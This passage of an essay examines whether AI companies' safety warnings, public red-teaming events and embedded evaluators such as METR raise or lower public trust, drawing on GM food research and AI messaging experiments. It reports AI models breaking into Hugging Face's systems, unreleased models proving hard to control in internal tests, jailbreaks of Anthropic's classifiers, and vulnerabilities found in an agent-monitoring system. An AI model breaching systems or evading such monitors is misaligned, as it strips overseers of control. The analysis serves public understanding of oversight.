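OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company also stopped training for a time, forced to by a security breach in the summer in which AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after an accident is harder to dismiss as publicity, but it is weaker evidence of how careful the company is when nothing has gone wrong.

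### Why sincerity may not earn trust

Even complete proof that the companies mean what they say might not make people trust them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the natural reaction of someone who thinks AI may soon be able to destroy the world and learns that its developers agree but are still building it at full speed. He suggests that she would wonder whether she was looking at "some kind of death cult". Sincere warnings could seem worse to her than cynical advertising, because they would mean the companies were knowingly risking her life.

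The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) draws the same conclusion about the November announcement in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever competitors do.

Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a version of this strategy. If governments can't agree on a global pause, he wants the companies that worry most about safety to be ahead, so they can use their lead for safety research before less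 careful rivals catch up. He admits this is dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better.

If he is right, sincere and insincere companies would both keep building, so the public can't tell them apart by whether they stop. It would have to watch how they use their lead, and most of that use happens out of sight.

### What employees say in private

Private opinions inside the companies are useful evidence of sincerity because they aren't meant for the public, and staff would probably be fairly relaxed if the warnings were only for show. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible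 to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so nobody can say what share of the staff "many" represents. Talk of astonishing unreleased models is also good publicity, even when it comes from employees. But some of the sources also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, or that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, which people trying to promote their employers would be unlikely to say.

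The report therefore makes the alarm more believable but weakens the companies' credibility. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. A reader could reasonably believe both statements and still want someone other than the executives to make the decision.

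### The duty to warn

Those who defend the warnings can accept that they may deepen suspicion and still say the companies were right to give them. A drug maker that suspects its pill damages the heart should tell patients, even if they then trust the company less. Some of that loss of trust would be justified, since patients who had thought the pill safe were mistaken. Likewise, if an AI model is dangerous, a warning succeeds when it makes people warier of the model.

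A rough calculation shows when the price is worth paying. Suppose that a danger has a 10% chance of being real, that it would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a warning would prevent 5% of that harm. On average the warning prevents

0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 units.

Suppose an AI company can warn the public about a risk that would do 100 units of harm, and the suspicion caused by the warning would do 2 units, perhaps because people avoid products that would have helped them. The company should warn if doing so prevents more than 2 units of harm. But suspicion can also make the warning less effective. If so many people dismiss it as hype that it prevents only 1 unit, the warning does more harm than good. A company that takes its duty to warn seriously therefore has a strong reason to leave sales material out of its warnings.

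The effect of the suspicion depends on who has to act. After the Mythos warning, a few dozen organizations had to repair their software, and they could do so despite public skepticism. Amodei's proposed laws, however, need support from voters and politicians. Distrust might even help him win it, since Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI in November's midterm elections, and people who think AI companies are reckless may want to restrain them. But people who think the companies are scheming may reject any rule that Anthropic recommends.

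## Do safety messages lower acceptance? Evidence from GM food and AI

Each of the four views predicts how people react when a company talks about safety. In Nevada, at Old Dalby and after the Mythos announcement, hardly anyone measured those reactions against a comparison group. Researchers have done so for GM food, which many Europeans refused in the late 1990s while its makers tried hard to persuade them, and they have begun to do so for AI.

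### Monsanto's advertisements in Britain

British shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In February 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway launched a puree labelled as made from GM tomatoes. According to *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (Scholderer, 2004), the chains had handed out leaflets and samples beforehand, and the puree cost about 10% less than the market average. Its market share rose quickly and fell when the promotion stopped, but there was no public outcry.

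That November, shipments of American soybeans reached European ports with a GM variety made by Monsanto mixed in, and nobody had told the buyers. Many people suspected the company of trying to get its beans into their food before they could object. Such suspicion was a particular problem in Britain, where, as Taylor-Gooby recounts in *Social Divisions of Trust*, the government had played down the danger of mad cow disease and then had to reverse itself.

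In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent £1 million on advertisements in the British press, in which it said it wanted a public debate "to encourage a positive understanding of food biotechnology". The columnist George Monbiot (1998), in *counter spun*, called the campaign "a masterpiece of Machiavellian subterfuge". Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution*, also written by critics, claims that Monsanto wanted to reassure people so it could avoid the question of labeling.

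In November Greenpeace obtained the company's polling, done by the American firm Greenberg Research. BioWorld reported that the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. Farmers Weekly's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998) gives the first figure as 35%. The pollsters admitted that each time they thought opinion had reached its lowest point, it fell further.

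Public opinion of GM was already souring before the advertisements appeared. The share of people with a negative view of the term "genetic modification" rose from 36% in October 1997 to 44% in May 1998, just before the campaign, and to 50% in September. That is a little over one percentage point a month before the campaign and one and a half afterwards. The difference is too small to mean much, and a lot else happened that summer. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai announced that GM potatoes had proved toxic to rats, a claim his data turned out not to support. Several newspapers were campaigning against GM food by the end of the year, and the Prince of Wales accused Monsanto of "playing God", according to Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK*. The advertisements did not stop the decline, but nobody can tell from these polls whether they made it worse.

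Monsanto's messages may even have worked on their intended audience. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* says the company was aiming at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society. The pollsters found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the social elite, although they partly credited the company's work with retailers.

One safety message in the memos also seems to have backfired. Support fell when the pollsters told focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved Monsanto's seed. After mad cow disease, the approval may have reminded people of earlier official assurances about beef. But focus groups are small, and the published extracts include no numbers.

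Being open did not protect companies either. On September 1, 1998, the day Germany's labeling rules took effect, Nestlé launched the Butterfinger, an American candy bar, with a GM label. Two other manufacturers had planned to launch GM products at the same time but pulled out at the last moment, leaving Nestlé's as the only labeled GM food on the market. Greenpeace picketed supermarkets in several cities. Within a week, most European retail chains had declared that they would not sell GM food until someone had established its safety and customers clearly wanted it. By labeling the bar, Nestlé had informed shoppers but also given campaigners a target. Because the damage came through protesters and nervous retailers, it does not show that shoppers changed their minds.

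Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, later conceded to an audience in London, "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded" (quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *genetically modified food debate*). The way Monsanto introduced its soybeans gave people some reason to distrust its openness, but no evidence that the beans were harmful. *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions* (Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues, 2018) notes that a panel of the US National Academies later concluded that the GM foods on the market were as safe to eat as conventional ones.

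### GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government funded GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops run by an independent board. It is the largest record of what Britons said when they discussed GM food at length, though it was not a company's demonstration of safety. The board held public meetings, focus groups and expert workshops, and received more than 36,000 questionnaires. It reported "public unease", widespread mistrust of government and a "hardening of attitudes" as the debate went on.

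Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and people with strong opinions were more likely to do so. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, investigated this by comparing the questionnaires with equivalent answers from a representative sample. Opinion was much less one-sided in the national survey held after the debate. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% of the 1,363 people interviewed at home between July and September were against GM food, 13% were in favor, and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Some 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, but 45% agreed that it could benefit consumers.

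FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes a 12-month evaluation of the British debate on GM food by researchers with behind-the-scenes access. They concluded that the debate had made opposition look stronger than it was. People who chose to spend an evening on GM crops were probably more hostile than average, while visitors to British nuclear plants were probably friendlier. A company that judges its safety demonstration by the people who attend, or who post about it afterwards, could therefore overestimate or underestimate public support.

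The organizers had partly foreseen this. According to the Open University, they recruited ten discussion groups, mostly of people who were not active on the issue, which met at the beginning and end of the debate as a check on the volunteers. Recruiting people solves the self-selection problem, but showing whether discussing GM food hardens attitudes would require a comparison with similar people who had not discussed it.

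Many people also doubted that public consultations were sincere. Taylor-Gooby cites a survey on science in which about 70% of respondents thought the government did not listen to the results, and far more saw consultations as public relations than thought they made a difference to policy. But the GM debate appears to have helped turn the government away from the policy it first preferred, and by early 2005 there was no immediate prospect of commercial GM crops in Britain.

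### Experiments on European shoppers

In an experiment published in 2003, Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer showed 1,650 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK either four beers or four yogurts and asked them to rank the products by preference. One product in each set was labelled GM and had some advantage. The GM beer was cheap and took less energy to brew, and the GM yogurt was fat-free and smooth without additives.

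The control group saw only the labeled products. Other people also received a four-page brochure with arguments from both sides, or a one-page leaflet on how genetic modification had improved the product. In Denmark and Germany, some saw a conventional advertisement. In the control group, 20.3% ranked the GM product first, compared with between 13.3% and 15.0% in the groups that received information or advertising. (Random choice would have given 25%.) Every approach, including the balanced brochure, lowered the appeal of the GM product.

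People's stated attitudes to GM food did not change. Scholderer and Frewer suggest that the material reminded people of an opinion they already held, and that they then chose accordingly. If so, a company in a disliked industry could lose sales by publishing a fair and accurate leaflet, even if the leaflet didn't worsen anyone's opinion of the technology.

The result holds for all the materials they tried, but it depends on a few people's choices. Scholderer's later reanalysis shows that the control group had only about 200 people, so about 41 of them picked the GM product. If ten of them had chosen something else, the control group's figure would have been about 15%, and the effect would have almost disappeared. Participants also didn't taste the products or pay for them, and none of the materials was mainly a promise of safety. The experiment suggests that talking about a disliked technology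 can put buyers off, whatever is said about it.

A 2002 experiment by Susan Miles and Frewer came closer to testing a safety message. They gave some of 1,150 people in Italy, Norway and the UK a page about new rules for tracing GM ingredients through the food chain and new methods of detecting them. People who read the page saw GM food as neither more nor less risky than people who had not read it, and they felt no more trust or control.

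A German experiment by Hans Peter Peters suggests why persuasion is so hard. Peters had 400 people think aloud while they read newspaper articles and watched television features about biotechnology. They voiced many more objections than favorable thoughts, and they objected more when the message was more positive. But they did not become more hostile, as their attitudes stayed the same overall.

Scholderer and Frewer's experiment also provides a rare measure of trust in the source. The brochures and leaflets carried the name of an invented industry association, an invented consumers' association or the European Commission, and readers rated the source afterwards. Scholderer found that people's earlier opinion of GM food explained 10% of the differences in how trustworthy they found the source, and the source's identity only 6%. He concluded that a respected consumer group could lose its credibility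 by speaking up for GM food.

That goes further than the evidence. Participants didn't rate the sources before reading, so opponents of GM food may have distrusted all three from the start. Average ratings also did not differ significantly between the leaflets promoting a product and the balanced brochure. If praising GM food had reduced trust in the source, the leaflets should have reduced it more than the brochure did.

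In a working paper from 2000 on the same project, Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues reported that people who thought the source honest were more likely to choose the GM product if they had received information about that product, whereas people who thought the source dishonest were more likely to choose it if they had received balanced information. This makes sense, because people don't expect a dishonest advocate to admit the other side's case. But the researchers could not control who found a source honest, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Shoppers in Denmark, Italy and the UK thought industry less honest than the other sources, but Germans trusted it as much as they trusted the consumers' association and the Commission.

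### People who already object

In work published in 2019 and described by ASU News, Nguyen Pham and Naomi Mandel tested a plain safety message in the United States. They ran three online surveys with about 900 participants in total, whom they grouped as strong or weak supporters or opponents of GM food. The message said that independent researchers and international agencies had found no risks to human health, and that GM foods were as safe as traditionally bred ones.

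The safety message did not change supporters' minds. Weak opponents became more accepting, but strong opponents became more hostile and were willing to pay more for food without GM ingredients. Mandel's explanation is that bringing up safety reminds strong opponents why they object.

Pham and Mandel's result is the clearest case of a safety message backfiring in the GM research, but it is confined to one group and rests on fairly few people. If the 900 participants were spread evenly over the three surveys and four types of opinion, each survey had about 75 people of each type, before any division by message. Larger studies mostly failed to reproduce the early backfire findings on political corrections, and this result also needs to be tested in a larger study before anyone bases a policy on it.

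They also tested an infographic that presented GM foods as more nutritious, cheaper and slower to spoil. It worked much better on strong opponents than the safety message did. This seems to conflict with Scholderer and Frewer, whose leaflets about benefits put shoppers off. The results may differ because the studies took place in different countries and decades, or because they made different comparisons. A message about benefits can do better than a safety message and still do worse than no message. Choosing a GM yogurt over three non-GM ones is also a harder test of acceptance than saying GM food is acceptable.

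Talking about benefits instead of safety can lead people to trust a product without good reason, and sales figures would not show this. Someone worried about allergies learns nothing about them from hearing that GM tomatoes keep longer. If she then buys the tomatoes, her trust in their safety is unwarranted, even though in this case they are safe.

In *The Role of Trust in Communicating Scientific Consensus*, Suldovsky and Akin (2023) told Americans that scientists agree GM crops are safe. On average, people then saw less risk to the environment, and adding information about benefits made them expect more benefits. But the message backfired among another group, people who had little trust in scientists working for industry.

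The message was about scientists in general, but a person who thinks companies buy research may take agreement among scientists as a sign of how much they have bought. Critics made roughly this argument after the National Academies' report, saying that some panel members had unreported financial conflicts of interest, such as corporate research funding or a patent on GM technology. An undisclosed conflict is a fair reason to give a study less weight, but it doesn't justify thinking the crops are more dangerous than they seemed before the study, unless one also believes scientists mostly announce agreement when there is something to hide.

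These two experiments suggest that a safety message helps among undecided people but backfires among those already convinced that they are being misled. Whether it is worth sending therefore depends on the size of each group. In the 2003 British survey, the undecided were the largest group, but opponents were nearly as numerous.

### Telling people that the research is open

Landrum and colleagues tested whether it helps to describe how an organization reached its conclusions, instead of just asking people to accept them as the earlier messages did. In June 2016 they had 1,097 Americans read a press release. Most of the releases announced a new GM soybean with better nutrition, from either an invented company called Virens or an invented agricultural college at the University of Pennsylvania. In one version the organization only pledged to take responsibility and make wise decisions, in language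 borrowed from Monsanto's website. In the other it said it registered its studies in advance, made its data public and explained its methods of analysis. Some people read a release from Monsanto, and a control group read about a baseball conference.

Readers trusted the university more than the company. Reading a statement about open research made them find both organizations more trustworthy, by about the same small amount. The statement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how trustworthy readers found the organization, compared with about 27% for their attitudes to GM food. Readers who saw it were less skeptical of the researchers but did not see them as more competent or more concerned for the public.

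Open research practices are a good basis for trust because they make it harder to hide a bad result. Landrum and colleagues cite a comparison of large clinical trials before and after the US government required researchers to register their plans. Before the rule, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, and afterwards only 2 of 25 did. A company that registers its safety tests is less free to report only the ones that went well. If the public understood this, it would have reason to react more strongly than it did.

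Nearly half of the participants thought that scientists already had to publish their data, and only about 20% knew that they usually don't. To the rest, Virens may have seemed to be boasting about something routine.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, after assigning people at random, the researchers dropped 94 who had been given the openness statement but did not notice it, about a quarter of those groups. They dropped nobody from the comparison groups on that ground, so the remaining readers of the statement were probably more attentive, and the effect on an ordinary audience may be smaller. Second, nobody saw Monsanto make the promise of openness. In an earlier national survey, 43.1% of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of Monsanto and 20.6% a favorable one. The experiment shows that an unknown company like Virens can gain a little trust this way, but it did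 not test whether a widely disliked company can.

### Messages about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly tested warnings. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 American adults' trust in chatbots for health information. A baseline group of 116 saw only the short disclaimer common in chatbots, that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards that each named a risk and showed a conversation in which it arose. In one conversation, a user mentions planning a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes that the partner is a husband. Everyone then saw the same five sample health conversations, without warnings.

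Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how the technology produces such errors made no clear difference. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but they still preferred a chatbot for company when lonely.

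A warning is supposed to lower trust, so this is not a failed demonstration. Without the cards, the people who understood the technology least trusted it most, and the cards lowered their trust more than other people's. Some of that trust probably needed correcting. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment also did not test whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones, so they may have come to trust every answer a little less without learning which ones to check.

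Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings that appear when a problem occurs. Their browser tool sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second AI model, by default from a different developer, which checks for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. The tool highlights any problem passage and explains the concern. In a two-week trial that ended with surveys, 45 frequent users came to think chatbots were correct less often, but their overall trust in chatbots did not fall. Nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, though this did not clearly change how they used the chatbots.

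This result is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to warn people without frightening them off, because users seem to have doubted particular answers without letting those doubts change their view of the product. But the trial compared people's responses only with their own earlier ones. It had no group that used chatbots for the same two weeks without warnings, so we can't know what the tool changed. With 45 people, the trial could also have missed a modest fall in trust.

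Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a fairer test of good news about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, they randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive message, a negative one or none. The positive message said that AI could lower energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. The negative one said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each message group, half read that the figures came from a scientist and half that they came from a news article.

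| Outcome, on a scale from −100 to 100 | Average with no message | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | Not reported | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |

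The positive message did not backfire. It made people more optimistic about AI and the environment, more willing to see the government subsidize AI-controlled heating and cooling, and more inclined to pay for a chatbot. The abstract also says it lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. When both versions of the message are combined, the drop could easily have been due to chance. Only the version attributed to the news produced a significant drop, of 6 points.

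If good news about AI makes people want even slightly fewer rules, a company with a dangerous product could gain both sales and weaker oversight by reassuring them. But Brodeur and colleagues tested claims about energy, and reassurance about safety might work differently.

The negative message had a larger effect than the positive one, and only the negative message also changed people's views of AI's effect on humanity. This resembles Slovic's asymmetry, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the messages also differed in subject. The positive message was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and so was more likely to affect opinions of AI in general.

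### Trust in the company and trust in the product

None of these AI experiments measured trust in a company. A frank warning could easily lower trust in a chatbot while raising trust in the company that gave it, and defenders of Anthropic's warnings might hope for that result. Zhou and colleagues did ask about honesty and care for the user's well-being, but they asked about AI assistants, not companies, and the cards did not come from a developer.

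| Study | Who was speaking | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Scholderer and Frewer | An industry group, a consumer group or the European Commission | Choice of product, attitude to GM food, and trust in the speaker |
| Pham and Mandel | Nobody named, but the message cited researchers and agencies | Acceptance of GM food |
| Suldovsky and Akin | Nobody named, but the message cited scientists | Beliefs about the risks and benefits of GM crops |
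| Landrum and colleagues | A company or a university | Trust in the organization and its researchers |
| Zhou and colleagues | The researchers | Trust in AI assistants, and confidence about when to use them |
| Elangovan and colleagues | A browser tool built by the researchers | Awareness of risks, and trust in chatbots |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A scientist or a news article | Beliefs about AI, and support for policies |

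Pollsters already have questions that measure trust in the AI industry separately from trust in the technology. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in the industry by asking, among other things, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of an AI. It measures trust in the technology by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I trust chatbots".

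No published experiment appears to have asked people such questions after showing some of them an AI company's own safety claim. Arguments about whether Anthropic's warnings raise or lower trust in the company therefore rest on analogy, anecdote and general polls. The GM research is the closest substitute, but it mostly tested claims about benefits, or safety claims from someone other than the company.

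The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a version without the safety material, or an article about something else. They would then ask separately about trust in the company and trust in its models, and repeat the questions some weeks later to see whether any effect fades, as it did with Obama's birth certificate.

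Detecting these effects would require a large sample, because they are likely to be small and the most interesting ones may be confined to people who already distrust the company. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If a quarter of the public strongly distrusts AI companies, detecting a backfire of that size among them would take about 1,600 people per group, or nearly 5,000 for three groups. At the $6 that Zhou and colleagues paid each participant, payments would total less than $30,000. Any large AI company could afford that, and some may have run similar tests in private, as Monsanto did with its focus groups.

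## Does it matter who runs and judges the test?

In the experiment on GM soybeans, readers trusted a university more than a company even when both made the same promises about open research. Pollsters have found a similar preference among Americans asked about AI, so a safety test might persuade more people if someone other than the developer ran it.

### Whom the public trusts

Anthropic (2026), itan AI developer, commissioned the largest of these polls, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. When asked whom they trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI, 15% said AI companies, 19% state and local government, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, and 43% independent experts.

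Anthropic had little reason to invent such an unflattering figure, but the question was about who should steer the technology, not who is good at testing it. Someone might think Anthropic's engineers are the best at finding flaws in Claude and still not want them to decide how fast AI advances.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults taken on June 18 and 19, 2026, while Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over a new model. Verasight asked them whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe", if they had to pick. Most respondents (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

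Some of the answers probably reflected politics more than views on testing. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans, whose party held the White House, preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also leaned toward the government, but less strongly.

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters about rules instead of trust. It surveyed them on June 10 and 11 through opt-in online panels. Given a choice between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. Support for federal oversight varied with the wording of the question, from 59% to 78% across eight versions.

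People want the government to review AI models even though only 20% trust it to make decisions about AI. Someone who distrusts two organizations can still sensibly want one to monitor the other. In Verasight's poll, 89% also supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

These polls show what people want, but they don't show how people would react if they got it. When Monsanto's pollsters told focus groups that British regulators had approved its seed, support fell. Most Americans have probably never heard of the organizations that test AI models, so an endorsement from one may not reassure them much.

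### Hackers in Las Vegas

A developer can also let the public do the testing. In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people took turns trying to make chatbots misbehave. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied the models, and the White House backed the event. The convention's AI Village and two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, organized it. They set 21 challenges on subjects such as false information, bias and leaks of private data, and gave each visitor 50 minutes at a laptop. The visitors included professional hackers and students whom the organizers had brought in from community colleges.

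The rules spared the developers most of the possible embarrassment. The models appeared under code names, so a participant who broke one did not know whose it was, and the organizers did not set out to rank the companies. A public test signals a company's confidence only if failure would hurt the company, so taking part in this one revealed little about how good a developer thought its model was. The anonymity may still have helped, because fewer companies might have taken part without it.

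The Associated Press reported at the time that the findings would not be public until about February, and that fixing the flaws would take time and millions of dollars. Humane Intelligence published its report in 2024, based on more than 17,000 conversations. No developer appears to have published a list of what it fixed as a result, so the public could not tell whether anyone had solved the problems the hackers found.

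Sorelle Friedler and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that this sort of exercise should supplement other ways of holding companies to account, not replace them. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, works best on well-defined flaws. A visitor with 50 minutes can find out whether a chatbot will say something offensive, but not whether a bank that uses it will treat its customers unfairly.

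The organizers changed the rules the next year. *To Err is AI* (2024), by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. This time everyone knew whose model it was. A panel from the developer's own safety program judged the reports, changed the model's documentation where a report showed a need, and paid the people who had found the problem. The second event produced more visible results than the first, even though the developer was now the judge.

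### Anthropic's challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic ran and judged a public test of its own safeguards. The safeguards, called constitutional classifiers, are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Earlier, 183 invited testers had spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every forbidden question. Anthropic then put a version online for a week. Anyone could try to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and Anthropic's software decided whether an answer counted.

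Anthropic offered no prize at first, and some people complained online that a rich company was asking hackers to work for nothing. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The technology site Ars Technica covered the challenge under the headline "Anthropic dares you to jailbreak its new AI model".

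Four participants beat the safeguards by passing all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Anthropic reported that 339 people had taken part, in more than 300,000 exchanges and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. It kept developing the classifiers. In May it used them to protect Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and opened a new bug bounty for attacks on them.

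Although Anthropic set the rules, this was a better test than the one at DEF CON in most of the ways that matter for signaling. Everyone knew whose safeguards they were attacking, and people who got through could have said so publicly if Anthropic had denied it. The company also published a result it would surely have preferred to avoid.

It is less clear how reassuring the result should be. Four of the 339 people succeeded, or about 1.2%. If 10,000 people attacked the same safeguards and the same share succeeded, about 118 would get through, and one of them could tell the rest how. However, contestants are not typical attackers. Many were probably more skilled than most criminals, but few can have worked on the problem for more than a week. The contest also covered only one danger, so it provided no evidence about others, such as hacking or a model acting on its own.

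Nobody seems to have polled the public before and after either DEF CON or the Anthropic challenge. The two events may have raised trust among people who follow computer security, where inviting attacks is normal, but most other people may not have noticed them.

### An evaluator inside the company

Visitors to an open testing event see only what the developer shows them. An outside evaluator, which tests a model and reports on its risks, can see much more if the developer grants access. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its early work with AI companies, METR signed nondisclosure agreements that left it no right to share its findings with outsiders.

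Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR now had "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It would instead show that information to evaluators, who would publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

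Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that Anthropic would not be able to silence the visiting evaluators. This was true of METR's conclusions but not of the evidence for them, as readers learned three weeks later.

On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had started the work in August, before the announcement, under terms that allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it printed a table of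 the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the public evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. A reader with only this evidence could fairly doubt that the pace had doubled, and would have to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supported the conclusion.

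Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, thinks the public got the verdict without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. His argument has some merit, since a safety assessment that helped every developer go faster would work against its own purpose. Outsiders also cannot guarantee that they will keep information confidential. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, although it says in *Updates* that it believes nobody reached sensitive information in either. But a company could also cite commercial secrecy to remove something embarrassing, and readers have no way to tell which reason applies.

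### What METR could see that the public could not

METR's access did reveal details that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

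Anthropic's public statement was not false, but a reader would probably have imagined something well short of two. The difference also mattered for policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

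METR had already shown that it was willing to criticize Anthropic. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In May, a METR review found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026).

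But METR depends on its host in other ways. Gyges (2026) answers *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No", arguing that METR is neither independent nor big enough, and that it has no authority Anthropic could not take away. The post appeared in September, before the terms were public, and its claims about independence and size need some qualification.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. It is funded by donations, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it would survive losing any one company's goodwill. It accepts free use of AI companies' models, which it needs for its research. Social ties are probably a bigger problem than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared center that also hosts some of those companies' employees.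 Gyges notes that an accountant with similar connections might have to decline an audit.

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews but did not try the unreleased models themselves or ask to. This effort was enough to examine one question in some depth, but not to check how a large company behaves from day to day. Six people with desks can do more, but their capacity is still small.

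The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its visitors to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But the law puts examiners there, so a bank can't send them home, and they can call on a regulator with real powers. Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment. In METR's earlier pilot with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Slovic's students very much liked the idea of a citizens' board with the power to shut down the plant, and METR has nothing like that power. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments might support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

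An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticize it. This reduces the value of its praise as evidence much more than the value of its criticism. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener is 50% confident that a model's risk is low before hearing from one of two evaluators.

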